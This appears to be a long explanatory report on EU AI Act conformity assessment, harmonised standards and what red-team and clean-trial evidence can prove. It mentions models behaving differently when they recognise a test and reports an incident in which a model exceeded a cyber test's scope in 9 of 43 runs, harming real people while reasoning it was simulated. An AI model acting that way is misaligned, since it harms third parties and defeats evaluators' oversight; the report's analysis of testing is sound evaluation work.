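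Providers must report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, the same limit as for medical devices. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

The EU also largely kept the rules for notified bodies. Under the European Commission's *Article 32*, certifiers that meet the relevant cited standards also get a presumption of conformity. A more useful addition is a list of codes that limits each body to particular types of AI. One code covers generative AI and systems built on general-purpose models, and another covers emerging technologies, including AI agents.

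### Who carries out the assessment?

For every Annex III area except biometrics, the provider must follow the internal control procedure in Annex VI, which involves no outside examiner. The provider checks that its quality system meets Article 17, examines its technical file against the requirements, and verifies that the design process and the plan for monitoring the system after sale match the file.

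This is laxer than the rule for circular saws, whose manufacturers lose the right to self-certify if standards don't cover every requirement. The provider of a program that ranks job applicants keeps that right even if no standard exists. The Commission can extend outside assessment to more Annex III systems, but it must consider how well internal control works and whether notified bodies have enough capacity.

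The rule for biometric systems is closer to the one for saws. A provider that applies harmonised standards or common specifications in full can choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body. It must use a notified body if neither exists or if it applies them only in part. It must also use one if the Commission has cited a standard with a restriction, but then the notified body assesses only the restricted part.

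AI in an Annex I product goes through the conformity assessment procedure in that product's law, with the AI requirements added. If that law lets manufacturers self-certify by following standards, they can do so only if they also apply standards or common specifications that cover all the AI requirements.

| | Standards cover everything and the provider follows them | Standards leave a gap or the provider departs from them |
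|---|---|---|
| Program that ranks job applicants | Provider alone | Provider alone |
| Face recognition at a stadium, where other laws allow it | Provider alone, if it wishes | Notified body |
| Tumour-detection software that needs a notified body under device law | Notified body | Notified body |

Providers normally choose their notified body, as manufacturers do. But if police, immigration or asylum authorities will use a biometric system that needs an outside assessment, a public market surveillance authority acts as the notified body.

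The other exception, which is new, puts the AI Office (the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models) in charge of outside assessments for certain systems. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms. The Commission must have a notified body do the assessments on its behalf. The provider still pays that body directly but presumably no longer chooses it. The exception will probably affect mainly biometric systems, because few other systems under the Office's supervision need an outside assessment.

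### What can a notified body see and test?

A provider that needs an outside assessment of a biometric system follows the procedure in the European Commission's *Annex VII*. It applies to a notified body with its technical file and a description of its quality system. The notified body then examines both. Its powers increase in steps:

- It gets full access to the training, validation and testing data where this is relevant and necessary for its work.
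- It can demand more evidence or further tests from the provider.
- If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".
- It can get access to the trained model and its parameters, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour, only if it needs this to judge conformity, has exhausted all other reasonable means, and gives reasons for its request.

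The directive under which TÜV certified PIP allowed notified bodies to run tests but did not require them to. The AI Act does require tests, but only if the body is dissatisfied with the provider's evidence. A body that reads the file uncritically will therefore never have to test. The *Schmitt* ruling had the same weakness.

The restriction on access to the model is harder to judge. A notified body can presumably test a system through its ordinary interface without meeting these conditions, since the power to test would otherwise be of little use. Toy laboratories break open a toy to measure the magnet inside whenever a test calls for it, but a notified body for AI has to try everything else before it can examine a model's parameters. The rule protects trade secrets, and for many systems an examiner may learn little from the parameters. But if a system behaves differently when it recognises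 a test, access to its internals could matter a great deal.

A system that passes gets a certificate valid for up to four years, or five if it belongs to an Annex I product. If a system fails because its training data doesn't meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain it before applying again.

After certification, the notified body audits the provider periodically and may test the system again. The European Commission's text sets no minimum number of audits and doesn't mention unannounced visits. The omission is surprising because the EU made such visits compulsory for medical devices after the PIP breast implant scandal. VDE, a German engineering association, says the draft standard prEN 18285 could help notified bodies apply the procedure consistently.

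### Thresholds fixed in advance

Article 9 requires providers to test a high-risk system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. A metric is what the provider measures, and a threshold is the result it considers good enough. The thresholds are probabilistic because an AI system usually makes some mistakes, so the provider has to decide how often the system may fail.

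Suppose the provider of a program that ranks job applicants decides that the program may wrongly reject at most 5 percent of qualified people. In a test on 1,000 qualified applicants, the program rejects 40, or 4 percent. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 3 to 5.4 percent, so the true rate could be above the limit. With 4,000 applicants and the same rate, the interval would narrow to about 3.4 to 4.7 percent. A careful provider would therefore decide before testing what error rate to allow, how many people to test, and how much uncertainty to accept. Article 9 doesn't specify any of these numbers.

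For toys, the standard sets one magnet limit that every manufacturer has to meet. Without a standard, an AI provider sets its own limit and judges whether its system meets it. The provider must also judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, as the designer of a press does.

Setting the threshold in advance stops a provider from trying several measures and reporting the most flattering one. Annex IV, which lists the contents of the technical file, supports this by requiring test logs and all test reports, dated and signed. Read literally, "all" includes bad results, like those Arconic withheld from the certifier of its cladding. But the provider does not have to give the thresholds to anyone outside the company before testing starts. It could run private trials, set a threshold it knows the system will meet, and then carry out the official test.

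Article 9 doesn't mention red-teaming. Article 15 requires systems to withstand outsiders' attempts to manipulate them, including through poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. A provider would find it hard to show this convincingly without attacking the system, but the Act doesn't expressly require such attacks.

### Separate rules for general-purpose models

The Act expressly requires adversarial testing only for general-purpose models with systemic risk, which are roughly the most capable models. It presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic calculations). The developer can contest this, and the Commission can also add models trained with less computation to the group.

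Under Article 55, the developer of such a model must evaluate it with standardised, state-of-the-art methods and conduct and document adversarial testing to find and reduce systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft and other attacks. Annex XI requires the model's documentation to describe, where applicable, internal or external adversarial testing, such as red-teaming.

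No notified body examines these models. Developers give their documentation to the AI Office on request, and the Office can investigate and penalise them. Until harmonised standards exist, developers can use a code of practice to show that they comply, but the European Union says that following a code gives no presumption of conformity.

So the Act requires adversarial testing of models that don't get a CE assessment, but doesn't expressly require it for the systems that do. This makes some sense, because a public authority is probably better placed than a commercial certifier to judge whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and few companies develop such models. But it also means that the people who assess systems built on a model may never see the strongest evidence about it.

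### How evidence about a model reaches a system's file

Suppose a small firm uses another company's model to build a program that ranks job applicants. The firm is the provider of the high-risk system, so it has to prove that the whole system meets the requirements, even though it didn't train the model and may know little about how it works.

The firm can get information about the model in three main ways. First, the model's developer must give firms that build on it enough documentation to understand its capabilities and limits and to comply with the Act. Trade secrets limit this duty, and developers of some open-source models are exempt from it. The developer must give the fuller documentation, which includes the evaluation results, to authorities on request, but does not have to give it to the firm.

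Second, the two companies must agree in writing on what information, technical access and other help the developer will provide. As amended, Article 25 expressly covers suppliers of AI models. The AI Office may recommend standard terms, but they would be voluntary. A small firm negotiating with one of the largest AI companies will probably have to accept whatever that company offers.

Third, if the firm turns a system that wasn't high-risk into one that is, the original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and failures, and give access for testing. This is the most useful of the three for anyone who wants red-team results. But the original provider can avoid the duty by clearly specifying that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one, and a cautious legal department may well say so in the terms of use.

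Whatever the firm receives, it still has to test its own system. A red-team report on the model could warn the firm about weaknesses to look for, but it may cover cyberattacks and biological weapons and not whether the finished system favours male applicants. The firm has also added its own instructions, data and filters, any of which could change the model's behaviour.

### What changed for machinery and medical devices

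According to Cuatrecasas, Parliament had wanted to move all the Annex I product laws out of the Act's main regime. The final deal moved only the machinery law. Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* reports that disagreement over the annex delayed the deal, which negotiators had expected in late April 2026.

Most of the AI Act therefore no longer applies directly to AI in machines. Instead, the Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, which has its own rules on self-certification. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028, reflect Articles 8 to 15 of the Act and its rules on quality systems, monitoring and incident reports, and give consistent protection. Manufacturers can use the AI Act's standards to get a presumption of conformity until there are separate standards for AI in machinery. If the Commission does this well, manufacturers will have one law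 to follow instead of two, and workers will be just as well protected.

Medical devices stayed in the main regime, although the Commission's separate proposal of December 2025 would take them out. For now, a device's notified body checks the AI requirements as part of the normal device assessment, with the powers over data, tests and models described in Annex VII. The 2026 amendments made several adjustments:

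- The Commission must specify by 2 August 2027 where device law and other product laws already give equivalent protection, so that manufacturers can skip the duplicate AI duty.
- Certifiers can use a single application for both laws, if the product law provides for one.
- Existing device certifiers can already assess AI if authorities have checked them against certain requirements of the AI Act, but they must apply for full authorisation by 28 January 2028.
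- The Commission must request joint standards, which Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes as a way for companies to follow one set of standards instead of two.

The deadline for certifiers falls about six months before the AI rules apply to devices. That isn't much time, given how long it took to authorise enough notified bodies under the Medical Device Regulation. The single application should help, but only if authorities can find enough assessors who understand AI.

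### Where the comparison with products breaks down

A provider can change an AI system every week after selling it, whereas a product like a drill stays much the same. The Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification". This is a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. If the system keeps learning after sale, changes that the provider described in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

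Under internal control, the provider decides whether a change is substantial, but it may not know about every change. If its system uses a model over the internet, the model's developer can replace or adjust that model, and the test results in the provider's file may then no longer describe the current system. PIP's file also stopped matching its product, but PIP knew that it had switched the gel.

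General-purpose AI also has far more uses than any product in the CE record. A hip implant has one job, so a registry can track how well it works. A chatbot can write a poem, explain a contract or rank job applicants. The Act deals with this by basing the assessment on a system's intended purpose and the misuse its provider can reasonably foresee. Many employers won't realise that if they adapt a general chatbot to rank applicants, they may become the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties that involves.

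CE laws deal mainly with injuries, whereas many AI systems are listed in Annex III because they could treat people unfairly. Fairness is harder for a laboratory to measure than a magnet's strength, because it has several competing definitions and a system may satisfy one while failing another. The Act partly makes up for this by giving duties to users of AI systems, which CE laws rarely do. Public bodies, and companies that use AI for credit scoring or for life and health insurance, must assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it.

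Unfair treatment is also harder to notice after the sale than a physical defect. Surgeons recorded the failing ASR hips in registries, and the failures were eventually counted. An employer must tell applicants that it uses a high-risk system, but those the system wrongly rejects can't see how it treated everyone else, so they may have no reason to complain.

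## What do the AI Act's standards ask providers to test?

The EU expected harmonised standards to specify much of what providers of high-risk AI systems must test. By early December 2026, the Commission had cited only one such standard for the AI Act, EN 18286, which covers the provider's quality system rather than the AI system. The draft standard on risk management describes how to plan and record tests, but lets the provider decide which results are good enough.

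### Why the standards are late

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21, their joint committee on AI, in June 2021. The European Commission asked them for standards in May 2023, while Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act. The Commission lists ten areas for the standards to cover: risk management, datasets, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment. All ten concern high-risk systems. Developers of general-purpose models have a code of practice instead.

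The first deadline was April 2025. That year the Commission issued a new request, adapted to the final text of the Act, and moved the deadline to August 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation from JTC 21 to member states. The committee blamed the delay on the complexity of the subject, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had never drafted a standard. Adam Leon Smith, in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, describes JTC 21 as the largest committee anyone in the field has seen, with hundreds of experts from 35 countries, and reports heated arguments about its working methods.

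Perhaps the most important reason, which Smith gives in another post, is that the Commission wants standards in areas with no established state of the art. A committee on machine guards can look up the width of a finger, but a committee on AI may have to write a test for a property that nobody can measure reliably, and extra meetings won't produce a method.

In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC took exceptional steps to publish the standards by the end of 2026. They asked JTC 21 to form a small group of its active experts to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The usual working groups would then give final comments on each draft before public enquiry. If the enquiry went well, the bodies could skip the formal vote, and JTC 21 would address any comments in the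 next edition.

This last step has a real drawback. If a children's charity notices during the enquiry that a draft overlooks a hazard, but the national bodies approve the draft anyway, the first edition will contain the gap, and providers may be able to rely on it for years. The Commission could still refuse to cite that edition or cite it with a restriction, so its check matters more than usual.

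### What EN 18286 covers

EN 18286 went to public enquiry in the autumn of 2025. The formal vote on it closed on 11 June 2026, according to iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). CEN and CENELEC adopted the standard on 12 July, and the Commission cited it in the Official Journal on 14 October through Implementing Decision 2026/2274, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The Commission announced the citation on 19 October, as Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* reports.

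The process took about three years and five months from the first request, about a year longer than EN 18031 took for radio equipment. Only three months of the process fell between adoption and citation, so the Commission's final check was not the main cause of delay in this case.

In its reply to an inquiry by the European Ombudsman in February 2026, the European Commission said it would assess the AI standards with its own staff instead of outside consultants. Seven of its officials follow JTC 21 as non-voting observers. In February 2025, about a dozen officials reviewed every draft and found problems with how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together, and what each one covered. A committee that hears about such problems early can fix them before the Commission's final check, although one quick citation doesn't prove that the others will go as smoothly.

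A provider that follows EN 18286 is presumed to comply with Article 17, the Act's rule on quality systems. This presumption does not cover the accuracy or fairness of the provider's AI system. Any restriction on the presumption would be in the Commission's decision, not in the standard.

CEN-CENELEC's enquiry draft, *Artificial intelligence — Quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2025), defines quality as compliance with the rules. ISO 9001, the best-known quality standard, also includes what customers expect. JTC 21 had to write a new text because the Commission had rejected ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard for managing AI, as a basis for Article 17. The Commission found that the standard's concept of risk and overall aim differed from the Act's.

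The draft has a clause on verification, which it defines as confirming with objective evidence that a product or process meets specified requirements. The evidence can come from a test, an inspection, an alternative calculation or a review of documents. For risks to fundamental rights, verification can include consulting the people affected, testing in real-world conditions, or a review by independent experts. In standards, "can" marks a possibility and not a duty, so this wording doesn't require providers to do any of the three.

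EN 18286, at least in draft, is a standard for a process. A provider that follows it should have a procedure for testing whether its program treats applicants fairly, and records showing that it carried out the procedure. The provider can do all this and still have an unfair program, just as PIP had an approved quality system throughout the years it filled implants with the wrong gel. According to CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), the consumer organisation ANEC, which helped to write the standard, welcomed it for turning legal requirements into "practical processes which can be verified". This description is fair, and it explains why the standard can't replace a test of the product.

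### Where the other drafts stand

As of July 2026, JTC 21 had published 18 documents and was working on another 35, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's standards authorities. Most of these, including technical reports, guidance, and a standard on the competence of AI ethicists, will never give a presumption of conformity. The table shows the documents that matter most for the Act. It draws on that list and on later project pages from national bodies and standards catalogues, such as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026) and iTeh Standards' *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026).

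| Subject | Standard | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|
| Quality management | EN 18286 | Cited on 14 October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public enquiry; German comment period ended on 11 November 2026 |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public enquiry, May to July 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Sent to public enquiry on 28 May 2026 |
| Transparency | prEN 18229-2 | German draft edition dated January 2027 |
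| Human oversight | prEN 18229-3 | Public enquiry; German comment period ended on 7 October 2026 |
| Accuracy | prEN 18229-4 | Project began on 4 August 2026 |
| Accuracy of computer vision | prEN 18281 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Datasets | prEN 18284 | Under development in July 2026 |
| Conformity assessment | prEN 18285 | Under development in July 2026 |

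National standards bodies run the enquiries at different times. Finland's comment period on the risk management standard ended on 9 July (SFS, 2026), while Germany's began on 11 September (DIN, *AI Risk Management*, 2026). German comments were still arriving in November, so CEN and CENELEC had little chance of finishing this standard by the end of 2026.

EN 18286 took about a year from the start of its enquiry to its citation. At the same pace, the Commission would cite the risk-management standard around May 2027, about seven months before the rules for Annex III systems apply to providers on 2 December 2027. For a standard on accuracy to be ready by then, it would have to enter its enquiry by about the end of 2026, less than five months after the project began, which seems unlikely. The later date for AI in regulated products, 2 August 2028, would be easier to meet.

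If standards are missing, the Commission can write common specifications itself. In February 2026 it had no plans to do so for the AI Act, but it would reconsider if JTC 21 delivered a standard that failed its assessment. It was also considering guidance to fill the gaps. Guidance could help providers, but it would not give them a presumption of conformity.

### Who sets the pass mark?

CEN-CENELEC's draft *AI Risk Management* (2026) sets no pass mark, though it is the best place to look for one, because Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test against thresholds that they have defined in advance. The draft requires providers to establish objective criteria for acceptable risk, "but does not specify acceptable risk levels". ISO 14971, the risk-management standard that makers of medical devices have used for years, contains an almost identical sentence.

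Under the draft, the provider's management adopts a policy for setting the criteria. The provider then identifies hazards, estimates the probability and severity of harm, and compares each risk with the criteria. If a risk is too high, the provider has to reduce it and evaluate the remaining risk. The draft also has clauses on test plans, testing in real-world conditions, and the monitoring and reporting of tests.

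The provider must take account of the generally acknowledged state of the art, and an annex deals with the objective evidence behind the provider's criteria. These provisions should make it harder to justify an absurdly loose limit. But two careful providers could still choose quite different limits for the same kind of system and both comply.

Leaving the number open makes sense because the standard has to work for both tumour detection and ranking job applicants, and no single error rate would suit both. The same difficulty arises with machines, and EN ISO 12100 also leaves the designer to decide when a risk is low enough.

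This freedom is harder to reconcile with the Commission's own checklist for harmonised standards. According to the Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, a standard should leave "no room for arbitrary choices", and its tests should be reproducible and allow objective verification. A choice with documented reasons isn't necessarily arbitrary, so the Commission may well accept the draft. But if it does, providers will be presumed to have managed risk properly even though no outsider has agreed on how much risk was acceptable.

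The cybersecurity draft seems to leave similar room for judgement. Its scope covers organisational and technical measures "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", according to CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026). The draft on computer vision looks more like a test standard, because its title mentions evaluation methods. But even with a good method for measuring accuracy, a provider still wouldn't know how accurate its system has to be.

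### Robustness, from the Act to the test report

In the amended text that Osborne Clarke published, Article 15 of the Act requires a high-risk system to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies that arise inside the system or in its surroundings, including those caused by the people who use it. The provider may rely on backups or fail-safe plans, and must tell users the level of robustness that it tested for and that they can expect.

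A provider would have had trouble finding a standard on this requirement in late 2026. JTC 21 had planned a combined standard on accuracy and robustness, and ISS's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), a Serbian project page, still listed it under that title in May 2026. The committee has since reused that standard's number for transparency. Work on accuracy restarted as a separate part in August, according to DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, and none of the four parts now has robustness in its subject. The Commission's request still includes robustness, so JTC 21 will presumably cover it somewhere, but it may be even further behind than accuracy.

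Until then, the provider can apply the general procedure in the risk-management draft. Take a program that ranks job applicants, and suppose that it reads scanned CVs badly. A hypothetical provider might proceed as follows:

1. It records the hazard, which is that a qualified person misses the shortlist because of a poor scan.
2. It decides that this should happen to at most 4 percent of qualified applicants, and writes down why.
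3. It plans a test with 2,000 CVs from qualified applicants who made the shortlist, and makes a blurred copy of each.
4. It runs the program on the copies and finds that 60 people, or 3 percent, drop off the shortlist.
5. It concludes that the risk is acceptable and puts the plan, the results and its reasoning in the risk-management file.

An inspector could check much of this, because another laboratory should get about the same 3 percent from the same CVs and the same version of the program. But the provider chose both the amount of blur and the limit, and another provider might have chosen differently. A heavier blur might have removed 200 people, and the same program would have failed with a limit of 2 percent.

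For toys, the standard fixes these decisions for everyone. A standard for AI could do something similar for one narrow use, for example by specifying a set of degraded CVs and a maximum loss. Providers would then have a strong reason to train their programs on those degradations, so someone would have to keep replacing the test set.

### International work on test methods

The international committee on AI, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42, has done more work on measurement. In July 2026, Portail Qualité counted 44 published standards from the committee and 48 in development. The published standards include a series on the robustness of neural networks and a technical specification on unwanted bias. Some of those in development cover how to measure the performance of classifiers and the accuracy of systems that process language.

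The most relevant project is the ISO/IEC 42119 series, *Testing of AI*, which was also still under development in July and has a part on red-teaming. None of the JTC 21 titles on Portail Qualité's list mentions red-teaming. The risk-management draft leaves room for it, though, because it defines foreseeable misuse to include intentional misuse and misuse that results from interaction with other AI systems. A provider that takes this definition seriously will probably need to have someone try to misuse its system.

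A provider that follows an international standard gets no presumption of conformity unless CEN or CENELEC adopts the standard and the Commission cites it. The Commission prefers to use international standards where they fit, but it rejected ISO/IEC 42001, which didn't match the law. The copyright dispute with ISO and IEC could also hinder their use. International test methods may still influence providers without being cited, since the risk-management draft refers providers to the state of the art. If most competent laboratories test a certain way, a provider that tests differently will need a good explanation.

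### How the drafts compare with machinery standards

The AI standards resemble EN ISO 12100, the top layer of machinery standards. JTC 21 is still working on the general procedure for AI, and almost no detailed standards exist below it. Machinery committees built up their detailed standards over decades, for machines that changed slowly.

AI providers also have less reason than machine makers to push for complete standards. Complete standards spare many machine makers an outside assessment, but most providers of Annex III systems can certify themselves anyway. They still have a reason to prefer flexible standards, which cost less to follow and give the same presumption of conformity. This is an inference from the rules, and no one has shown that these incentives influenced JTC 21's drafts.

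The lack of pass marks will probably matter less for physical hazards than for unfair treatment. A hospital can compare tumour-detection software with its own doctors to judge roughly how many missed tumours would be too many. People agree less about what to count when measuring unfair treatment.

### Can engineers settle a question of fundamental rights?

Soon after the Commission proposed the law, Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius wrote in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) that they expected much of the real rule-making to happen in standards bodies, which had little experience with fundamental rights and gave the public little influence. In *The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* (2024), Mélanie Gornet and Winston Maxwell doubt that technical standards are suited to the value judgements these rights involve.

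Suppose a hiring program wrongly rejects 5 percent of qualified men and 8 percent of qualified women. Engineers can measure both figures and work out whether chance explains the gap. Whether the gap is lawful may depend on why it arises, whether the employer can justify it, and whether a fairer method was available. A court would normally decide that case by case, after hearing both sides.

The risk-management draft has an annex on fundamental rights, which covers differences in how rights are protected and ways to set criteria for acceptable interference. The annex is informative, so providers don't have to follow it. JTC 21 is also preparing a technical report on assessing impacts on fundamental rights. The drafters seem to agree with their critics that a standard shouldn't state how much discrimination is acceptable.

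But under the draft, the provider still has to decide before the system goes on sale. This is arguably worse than letting a committee decide, because a committee at least includes consumer groups and trade unions and publishes its draft for comment. A provider can consult the people affected by its system but has a financial interest in the decision.

The best defence of the draft is that providers would make these decisions anyway, and a standard at least makes them write down their criteria, which gives an inspector or a court something to examine. Discrimination law still applies, so someone unfairly rejected by a program can still sue the employer. The presumption mainly affects market surveillance authorities, which would have to show that a provider with a complete file had broken the law.

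### The fight over who writes the standards

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 that a few large companies dominated the work on AI standards. Since harmonised standards are part of EU law, it wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes, make consultants name their clients, and improve the balance of interests.

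The two sides also disagree about the makeup of JTC 21. The campaign group's report *Bias baked in* (2025) put companies and consultancies at 55 percent of its members. The Commission replied that it has no official figures, but cited a March 2025 questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts. Both could be right if some independents are consultants. Outsiders can't check, because the questionnaire results are on CEN-CENELEC's internal platform, which otherwise shows only the national body that appointed each expert. The code of conduct also forbids participants to reveal one another's affiliations without consent.

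Headcount may not be the best measure of influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for the standards on quality management, risk management and conformity assessment, and ANEC has experts in every working group. But keeping up with years of meetings is expensive. The EU pays the trade union confederation ETUC about €366,000 a year for all its work on standards, including AI, and a large technology company could easily spend more.

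The Commission defended industry's role by saying that companies have the technical knowledge and will have to use the standards. It also rejected applying the rules for its own expert groups to the people who write the standards, because those rules require members to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude every company that sells AI systems. This is a good argument against banning experts who have conflicts, but a poor one against requiring them to disclose those conflicts, since an engineer can name her employer and continue drafting.

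The Commission and the European Ombudsman disagree on legal grounds about releasing the minutes. The Commission argued that drafts have no legal effect before citation, so the 2024 ruling on free access to standards gives the public no right to see the documents behind them. It added that disclosure would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. In *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* (2026), Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho replied that the Court had taken no position on such documents. Her reading seems right. The ruling doesn't require the Commission to release the minutes, but it doesn't rule out a public interest in them either.

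CEN and CENELEC pointed to their public enquiries, a website and a newsletter on inclusiveness with about 500 subscribers, and said they had done more to inform the public about these standards than about others. An enquiry lets people comment on a draft, but it doesn't show who argued for a weaker clause or what the committee rejected.

Anjinho closed the inquiry on 25 November 2026. She found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission holds the standards bodies to account and reviews the substance of their work (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). She still asked the Commission to use the means it has to make the standards bodies' procedures more transparent, and announced the request two days later (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

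Her suggestions aren't binding, but the Commission has some leverage. It helps fund the work, and its request already requires CEN and CENELEC to report every six months on how they involve small firms and civil society. It could ask them to publish those reports, with a breakdown of the experts by employer, without changing who may take part.

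## What can a red-team report prove in a conformity assessment?

The EU AI Act doesn't expressly require providers of high-risk AI systems to do red-teaming, which means deliberately trying to make a system fail or misbehave. Providers may still include red-team reports in their technical files, because they have to show somehow that outsiders can't easily manipulate their systems.

A red-team report can prove that a system has a particular flaw. It is much weaker evidence that the system has no serious flaws, and its value for that purpose depends on details a provider can easily leave out.

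### What belongs in the report

Suppose a firm sells a program that ranks job applicants. It hires testers to find out whether an unqualified person could get onto the shortlist by manipulating a CV. Their report would need at least these details:

| Detail | Hypothetical entry | Why a reader needs it |
|---|---|---|
| System version | Program 2.3, using the model available on 1 June | To check that the firm tested what it sells |
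| Threat | An unqualified applicant manipulates a CV | To see which dangers the test left out |
| Testers | Two security specialists from outside the firm | To judge their skill |
| Effort | Ten working days | To judge how much a clean result means |
| Access | They could upload CVs and see the scores, but not the program's instructions | To compare them with real attackers |
| Attempts | 400, all logged | To put the successes in proportion |
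| Successes | 3 unqualified CVs reached the shortlist | To reproduce each one |
| Fixes | A new filter, which the testers attacked again with fresh CVs | To see whether the fix works beyond the original three cases |

The testers also have to define success. They could count any rise in an unqualified applicant's score, or only a place on the shortlist, and the first definition would give a much higher success rate. In large tests, another AI model often judges whether each result meets the definition. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) warn in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that such a model's judgments often poorly reflect the definition the testers had in mind.

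The independent evaluator METR was fairly open about such details in its summary on Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2 (METR, 2026). METR tested the model's ability to do AI research, which is not red-teaming, but the same questions apply. It made its observations on 23 September, using an early snapshot of the model, ordinary programming access and some information from Anthropic, and published them on 9 November. Anthropic could review and edit the text, and METR signed off on the final version. A reader who knows this can at least ask whether the model changed in the seven weeks before publication.

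### Finding a flaw and finding none

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body, tested the hacking skills of an earlier model, Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations.

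Those nine runs prove that the model could do this, and no number of clean runs would change that. The nine runs don't prove that customers would see the same behaviour, because the institute had left internet access on and Anthropic's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. The rate is also uncertain, at 21 percent (nine of 43 runs) with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 11 to 35 percent.

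A shorter test could easily have missed the problem. If each run had a 21 percent chance of failing, a tester who stopped after five runs would have seen no failures about 31 percent of the time, and one who stopped after ten would have seen none about 10 percent of the time.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, recommend treating bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This seems right, because wrongly dismissing real people as simulated makes a model dangerous. A provider might still object that the model thought the whole situation was a simulation. In replays of the test, the researchers found that the model often reasoned this way, but gave invalid grounds for it. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when they asked it directly, it answered that an attack would harm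 real people.

A clean result means little unless the testers state how hard they tried. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* states that every system the institute tested could be bypassed in some way. But the time its testers needed to find a general way round a model's safety rules rose about 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours. A one-hour test would have found the older model's flaw but missed the newer model's.

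The legal significance of a flaw found by a red team is unclear. If skilled testers can get round every system, a rule that fails a system after one successful attack would ban them all. The AI Act requires an "appropriate" level of cybersecurity, so an examiner would have to decide whether a flaw that took ten days to find is acceptable in a hiring program.

### What 300 clean trials show

Statistics can put a limit on what a clean result means for ordinary failures, such as misreading a CV. If a program fails at a rate p, the chance that it gets through n independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent:

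upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows at a million uses a day |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 95,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 1 |

The true failure rate may be far below the bound, or even zero. But an assessor can't tell from 300 clean trials whether a system never fails or fails 5,000 times a day. For a hiring program that reads 10,000 CVs a year, the same bound allows up to 100 failures a year. An employer might tolerate that many if each one means a short delay, but not if each means a lost job.

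One failure in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate from 1 to about 1.6 percent. If the provider fixes the fault and repeats the same trials without a failure, that shows only that the program now handles those cases. To claim the 1 percent bound again, the provider needs 300 new cases without a failure.

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 AI models on 544 questions that most people find easy, in 136 groups of four similar questions, and ran each question six times. Many of the models got at least one right answer in every group. The paper still reported this perfect score with an interval of 97.3 to 100 percent. The formula above would put the lower end at about 97.8 percent because it calculates a one-sided bound.

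### Why trials are rarely independent

The formula assumes that the trials are independent and that they represent how people will use the system. The exam shows that the first assumption can fail even without an attacker. The best model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was right on 97.8 percent of single tries. If its errors had been independent, it would have gotten all 16 answers in a group right (four questions, four tries each) about 70 percent of the time. It did so 92.4 percent of the time, so the errors must have clustered on certain questions.

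Clustering makes repeated trials less informative. Suppose a tester runs 10 questions 30 times each and sees no failure. If the 300 trials were independent, the upper bound on the failure rate would be 1 percent. In the extreme case where a model always gives the same result on the same question, the tester has effectively run only 10 trials, and the bound is 26 percent.

Small changes to a question can also greatly change how often models fail. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant. The models failed that variant in 78 of 108 tries, and the other three variants in 11 of 324. A tester who left out that variant would have called the models reliable. At least one model had failed each of the exam's questions during development, so the exam's failure rates don't apply to ordinary use, but its evidence that failures cluster probably does.

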